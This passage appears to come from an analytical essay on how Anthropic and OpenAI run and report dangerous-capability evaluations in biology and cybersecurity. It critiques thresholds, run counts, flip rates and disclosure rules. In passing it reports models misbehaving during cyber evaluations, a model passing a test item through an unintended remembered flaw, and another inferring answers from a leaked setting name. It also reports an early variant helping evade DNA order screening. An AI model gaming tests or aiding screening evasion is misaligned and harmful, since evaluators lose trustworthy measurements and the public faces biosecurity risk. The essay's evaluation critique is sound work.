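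Anthropic also judged that Mythos Preview was below CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It based this on the model's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement, after a full set of tests that included expert red-teaming and trials with human participants.

A month later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic argued that the new model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, so it carried over the earlier CB-2 conclusion. It ran only automated biological tests and left out the red-teaming and the trials. For AI research, it relied mainly on its version of the ECI, an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. Opus 4.8 scored between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on this index.

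The table shows selected results from the automated biological tests. The RNA prediction rows show how well a model ranked sequences, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion, full successes | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
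| RNA design, best sequence | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| RNA prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| RNA prediction, top 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| AAV capsid packaging, reasoning only | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Anthropic's full table has 21 scores, counting the screening test's five criteria separately. Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8 on 16 of them and tied on three. On nine general life-science tests, Opus 4.8 did better on one, tied on one and did worse on seven. "Does not advance the frontier" is therefore well supported as a statement about overall capability, but it is harder to reconcile with the two evaluations where Opus 4.8 did better.

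One was the screening test, where Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview chose a reasonable approach and the grading program wrongly penalised it. There is some independent support for this in the card for Opus 4, where Anthropic noted a year earlier that newer models were losing points on one criterion because they approached the techniques differently. The scores for the separate criteria also suggest a narrow problem. Mythos Preview had a higher simple average over the five criteria than Opus 4.8 (0.77 against 0.71) but scored only 0.088 on one of them. A low score on one necessary step can prevent any full success, whatever the average.

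This explanation shows that zero is probably too low for Mythos Preview, but not that a corrected grader would have given it seven or more. Anthropic could have regraded the same answers by hand, but it reported no such check. Anthropic's other argument is stronger. The screening test concerns the threshold for known weapons, called CB-1, and Anthropic already applies the CB-1 safeguards to new models at the public frontier. It also does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the result could not have changed the safeguards.

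The test's criterion had also changed. Anthropic now treats success on all ten pathogens against at least one screening method as a sign of low concern, and success on one pathogen against every method as a sign of high concern. Opus 4.8 succeeded on seven pathogens, so it does not meet the first criterion. If the model had a 0.7 chance of success on each pathogen, it would succeed on all ten in under 3% of runs. Under the 2025 rule, success on one pathogen would have been enough if the design evaded several methods. Anthropic did not say whether any of the seven designs did.

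The other exception was RNA prediction, which bears directly on CB-2. Opus 4.8 ranked the whole set of sequences slightly better than Mythos Preview did. Anthropic argued that accuracy matters only at the top of the ranking, because a researcher would build only those sequences. It therefore added a score for the top 5%, on which Opus 4.8 did much worse.

The reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic introduced this score in the same card as the result it helped to explain. Anthropic had not set a threshold for the new score, and on the original score Opus 4.8 exceeded the 90th percentile of human participants. A company that can choose a measure after seeing the results will often find one that supports its conclusion. Anthropic could have avoided this doubt by choosing the measure in advance.

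Chance is a simpler possible explanation for Opus 4.8's lead of 0.018, but Anthropic did not use it. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts, so the standard error of the difference between two averages is half the standard deviation of a single attempt. The lead is at least twice that standard error only if the standard deviation is 0.018 or less. If it is larger, which seems likely for an open-ended task, the lead is not clear evidence that Opus 4.8 was better.

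Critics argue that to apply a conclusion about Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8, Anthropic needed to show that Opus 4.8 was no more capable on any relevant skill, and that an overall comparison cannot show this. Google's use of general benchmarks to decide whether to repeat tests has the same weakness. The weakness matters less in Anthropic's case because Anthropic ran the automated biological tests on Opus 4.8 and examined both exceptions, except for skills that only red-teaming and human trials can measure, where it matters more because Anthropic did not repeat those.

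Another objection is that Anthropic changed the wording of the CB-2 threshold just before the release. Previously, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors create and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Under version 3.3 of the policy, it has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such work requires. Critics say this is a higher bar and that a model below it might still have crossed the old one. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and says its earlier arguments hold under both wordings. It had assessed Mythos Preview under the old wording, so the objection matters only if the comparison between the two models fails.

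The two releases would differ in risk even if the capability comparison were sound, because Mythos Preview went to selected partners and Opus 4.8 went to the public. Anthropic considered the additional routes to harm from public release when it assessed misaligned behaviour, and it relied on filters and monitoring to prevent biological misuse. The safety of the public release therefore depended on those safeguards as well as on the scores.

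### From Fable 5 to Mythos 5.1

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. Because this model advanced the frontier, Anthropic could not rely on an earlier conclusion and evaluated the model directly against the thresholds.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, but Anthropic thought it could probably speed up expert teams and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic therefore restricted Fable 5's access to advanced biology even though it judged the model to be below the threshold. Vetted users could apply for the full abilities of Mythos 5.

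Under a strict yes-or-no rule, a model just below the threshold would have needed no extra safeguards. Anthropic added safeguards early, which made the threshold's exact position and any measurement error less important.

The evidence for the judgement came from small groups. The trial on catastrophic biological scenarios had five teams of three people. In the chemical trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. With groups that small, even a difference of one standard deviation between the group averages would be only about 1.4 standard errors. A trial of this size can detect a very large effect, and the participants' written work can show how a model helps, but the trial cannot measure precisely how close a model is to a threshold.

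Anthropic ran the trials, the red-teaming and the CB-1 tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5 without refusal training, and ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final version. It expected the two versions to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but had not compared them directly. Its conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about two snapshots, as Google's did in its weapons tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Each company could have tested its assumption by comparing the snapshots' item-level results.

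For its next two models, Anthropic went back to comparing each one with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, again stated that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. It considered Opus 5's AI research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5 and concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed the research threshold. Small differences can accumulate over repeated comparisons. If each new model may exceed its reference on one or two skills, a later model could have several abilities that nobody has examined with the full set of tests. A fresh evaluation, such as the one for Mythos 5, provides a new reference for later comparisons.

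The judgement can also change when test scores do not. With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after incidents in which models had behaved badly during cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents would not have been detected by any capability threshold.

Anthropic again concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. Some critics agreed with the conclusion but thought it relied too heavily on a few experts' opinions. They wanted more participants, new automated tests and an outside check of the biological evidence. They also suspected that a limit of one million tokens on the RNA task had kept the model from showing its full ability. If so, repeating the test under the same limit would give a stable score that was too low.

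### Attempts, margins and item results

The system cards reported results less uniformly as the fixed thresholds became less important. In 2025 Anthropic gave ten-run averages for the software problems, scores with margins for creative biology (such as 0.48 ± 0.08), and cyber results by category and difficulty. Opus 4, for example, solved 8 of 22 cryptography challenges, including two of the nine hard ones, with 30 attempts at each. Sonnet 4 also solved two of the hard ones, but Anthropic did not say which ones either model solved, so readers cannot tell whether they were the same two.

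For Opus 4.8, Anthropic plotted individual attempts on the RNA and AAV tests, which gives some idea of how much they varied. However, its main RNA chart left out attempts that scored below the human median, so it does not show the full spread. Anthropic gave no comparable detail in its text for the virology tests or the screening test, and did not identify the seven pathogens. It also stopped publishing scores for the automated AI research tasks because recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them. Instead, it described failures that employees had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 work sessions. These examples show what kinds of mistakes the model makes, but they do not give a failure rate without a count of successes on the same kinds of work.

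Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of the biological items, but that reason does not apply to the hard SWE-bench problems, which are public. A list of how often each model solved each of the 45 problems would have shown whether Opus 4.5 gained its extra 0.6 problems by doing slightly better across the set or by solving several new problems and losing others.

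## Reporting rules at OpenAI, in government and in industry

Google's and Anthropic's reports rarely show whether a model passed the same items twice. OpenAI's reports don't show this for most tests either, but for some they give enough detail to narrow down the possibilities. European and Californian rules require developers to report on their evaluations, but not to give results for each item.

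### How OpenAI rates a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI can rate a model as High or Critical, and either rating calls for stronger safeguards. Like most developers' capability thresholds, the thresholds for these ratings are descriptions rather than scores. In biology, for example, a model is rated High if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the current version, called the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague".

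OpenAI applies these descriptions by setting an indicative threshold for each test, often the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High rating in biology. Because the model refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also gives an adjusted score that counts refusals as passes.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Score | Adjusted score |
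|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Three of the four adjusted scores were above their thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated the model as High. It also considered red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory studies. The card gives no rule for how many thresholds a model has to exceed, so an outsider cannot calculate the chance that a rerun would change the rating.

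A score of 55.78% on the 322-question virology test equals 179.6 correct answers. The test gives no partial credit, so OpenAI must have run it more than once. Five is the smallest number of runs that fits both virology scores. The card's text doesn't give the number of runs or how often the result for a question changed between runs.

On the tacit-knowledge test, the result depended more on how refusals were counted than on chance. The two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Counting the refusals as passes gives 54, six more than the 48 needed, while counting them as failures gives 38, ten too few. With an average of 54, the flip rate can't exceed 18%, so a single run would fall below 48 less than 1% of the time. The adjusted score also hides some changes, since a question the model refuses in one run and answers correctly in the next counts as a pass both times.

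OpenAI used four prediction tests for the Critical rating in biology, and Astra missed all four thresholds. It came closest on a test of predicting how efficiently 1,100 variants of a virus's shell package genetic material. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory measurements, compared with 0.529 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a threshold of 0.600. Despite their nearly equal scores, the two models may have been right about different variants. Two sets of predictions that each correlate at 0.53 with the measurements can correlate with each other at anything from −0.44 to 1.

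### Cyber tests and the Critical rating

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The table shows how OpenAI and Irregular, the outside security laboratory that ran the last test, scored some of the cyber tests.

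| Test | Items | Scoring rule | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | Combines progress from five attempts, with full credit if any attempt can run arbitrary code | 100% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs to reverse-engineer | All six objectives required, scored for one attempt and for the best of four | 99.2% with four attempts |
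| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets, nearly all with previously unknown flaws | Model must recover a secret string | 10 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 long attack scenarios | Solved at least once, plus the average success rate | 9 of 10, 59% on average |

A model with two perfect scores on ExploitBench would have passed the same 41 items twice, but it might not pass them reliably. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt at each item would still get a perfect score in 27% of runs. Astra's success rate was probably much higher, because it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

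A pass on this test also did not always show the skill the item was meant to measure. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different known flaw and succeeded with that one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test that uses 20 flaws made public more recently. In this test, Astra ran arbitrary code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

SRE-Bench and CyScenarioBench are more informative because each has two measures of success. On SRE-Bench, one is the number of programs solved in at least one of four attempts, and the other is the average number solved per attempt. Only programs solved in some attempts but not others add to the gap between the two measures, and each adds at most 0.75. A gap of 15 percentage points would therefore mean that at least 20% of the programs had mixed results.

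If Astra had solved the same nine scenarios every time, its average success rate on CyScenarioBench would have been 90%. It was 59%, so some of its results must have varied. Its flip rate could have been anywhere from a few percent to 41%, depending on how the successes were spread over the nine scenarios. Publishing the success rate for each of the nine would have let readers calculate the flip rate.

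OpenAI reports Sandbox Bench results by type of target. Astra solved four of five runtimes (the software that executes programs), five of 14 file parsers and one of three network proxies. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one runtime and nothing else. Astra solved ten times as many targets as Sol, but readers cannot tell whether it solved the runtime that Sol did, because that may have been the one Astra missed.

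OpenAI also based the Critical rating on demonstrations against real software. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. One success proves that an attack is possible, so repeating these demonstrations would mainly show the resources an attack requires.

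Repetition matters more when a model fails. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's experts saw successes on targets they considered hardened. The targets differed, and OpenAI let Astra work for many hours with up to 64 subagents. A developer with only Irregular's result might have chosen a lower rating.

### GPT-6.2 and outside evaluators

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, separates the tests used for the ratings from "additional informational assessments". This makes it easier to see which unstable results could affect a decision. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the ratings, which are again Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model released outside OpenAI with a High rating for AI self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, scores on the tests for High biological capability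 fell slightly, but the rating did not change.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is an outside evaluation of the same update. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran its virology test at least ten times on each model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. With 322 questions, ten runs each and a flip rate of 20%, the difference between two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so chance variation between runs probably does not explain the gain. The new model scored lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

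SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores instead of counting them as passes. By that method, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%, on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test. Anyone comparing two reports therefore needs to know how each evaluator counted refusals.

A test with only one item makes it easy to tell whether a model passed the same item twice. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run of a simulated attack on a well-defended network, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs put the pass probability above 78% with 95% confidence.

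### Binding duties

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter asks signatories to make their evaluations valid and reproducible. Reproducible means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. The chapter doesn't set a number of runs or a maximum flip rate, so a developer could call two runs with nearly equal totals consistent even if a fifth of the item verdicts had changed.

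Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must explain how they ran and scored each evaluation and how the scores compare across model versions, and it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If two reports each sampled five items from a 50-item test, the samples would have half an item in common on average. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the public receives at most a summary.

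California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't require repeated runs, margins of error or item-level results, and developers may redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety. However, they must follow their own frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised in its framework to repeat its tests and publish flip rates, California could enforce that promise.

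OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

### Voluntary guidance

US guidance goes further on item results, but it is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft guidance, called AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", according to a comment Princeton University researchers sent to NIST. The draft also treats the number of attempts per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

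The researchers wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to recommend reporting how much each task's results vary between runs. Without this change, readers could not tell real changes from chance in published results for individual tasks. The researchers used five runs per task in their own work.

A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, recommends analyzing results with generalized linear mixed models, a family of regression models that includes the Rasch formula and can estimate the difficulty of each item. NIST tested the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, notes that this depends on specifying the statistical model correctly. Evaluators who use these methods need the item-level data anyway, so publishing a masked version would take little extra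 work.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued best practices for automated evaluations in July. They do not cover how to interpret results. Many of the practices also apply to agents, but agent evaluations are left to other documents. Most of the cyber tests behind OpenAI's Critical rating are agent evaluations. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, sets out general disclosure principles meant for all kinds of evaluators.

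Industry guidance is also voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has published reports on capability assessment and cyber thresholds. Independent evaluators have their own transparency standard, AEF-1, and SecureBio's full technical report includes a review of its GPT-6.2 work against that standard.

### What a sufficient report would contain

Readers could see whether a model passed the same items twice, and whether it matters, if a report gave the number of attempts per item, each item's pass rate under a masked name, the flip rate, and the chance that a rerun would change the decision. In the following invented example, the developer gives each version of a model 20 attempts at each of six items. The gate requires stronger safeguards if the model passes at least four items in a run with one attempt per item.

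| Masked item | Older version, passes out of 20 | Newer version, passes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| K7 | 20 | 20 |
| Q2 | 18 | 18 |
| M4 | 16 | 6 |
| T9 | 10 | 10 |
| B5 | 2 | 2 |
| X3 | 0 | 10 |
| **Average pass rate** | 55% | 55% |
| **Flip rate** | 20% | 30% |
| **Chance of passing at least four items in a run** | 41% | 41% |

The last two rows treat the observed pass rates as the true pass probabilities. Both versions have the same average and the same chance of triggering the safeguards. If a developer made a single run and the model passed three items, a rerun would reverse the decision 41% of the time. That is reason enough for the developer to base the decision on more than one run.

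Only the item rows show that the newer version can do X3, which the older one never did. If X3 is an attack step that had previously stopped the model, the newer version is more dangerous even though its average is unchanged. Readers need the number of attempts to judge how firm that conclusion is. After failing all 20 attempts, the older version could still have a pass probability of up to 14% at 95% confidence, but this is far below the 50% that the newer version achieved.

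A reader can use the same table to calculate results under the any-success rule for any number of attempts. For reports to be comparable over time, the developer would have to keep the same masked names and say how it counted refusals.

### The case against full release

Published test items can end up in the training data of later models, which may then pass them from memory, weakening the test. Astra succeeded on ExploitBench with a flaw it remembered, so OpenAI had to build a new set. Masked names avoid this problem because a model cannot learn anything from them.

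But the masked names must be meaningless. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without knowing how many did. Some interim versions of Astra worked out that only one did, because the name of a setting included the words "single_true". A masked name such as "kernel-exploit-3" could reveal just as much.

Detailed results could also help attackers. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into because their makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a similar concern about an exercise in which two experts used a version of the model without safeguards to look for ideas for new biological threats. OpenAI kept the specific findings private because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas.

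A table of masked pass rates reveals none of this, but it leaves out what each item tests. If the developer added a skill label to each row, both defenders and attackers could see which attack steps had become easier. Without labels, the public could check whether the results had changed but not how dangerous the changes were. For tests such as ExploitBench, whose flaws are already public, secrecy is a weak reason to withhold item results.

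The time and expert supervision required are a stronger objection to repeating the longest tests. The browser attack took Astra 41 hours in total, so ten repeats would take 410 hours of running time. Developers could limit such repeats to the items that might change a decision. The objection doesn't apply to attempts that a developer has already made. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at every ExploitBench flaw and could publish the number of successes for each with almost no extra work.

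Outside evaluators can examine results that are too sensitive to publish, and their findings can affect a release. SecureBio asked an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the separate biological filters turned off, for help evading DNA order screening. It refused 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

This kind of access depends on the developer's cooperation and can be short. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, and it received updated versions partway through. An evaluator who could see the item results could still calculate the flip rate and the chance of a different decision, and publish both without revealing any test item.
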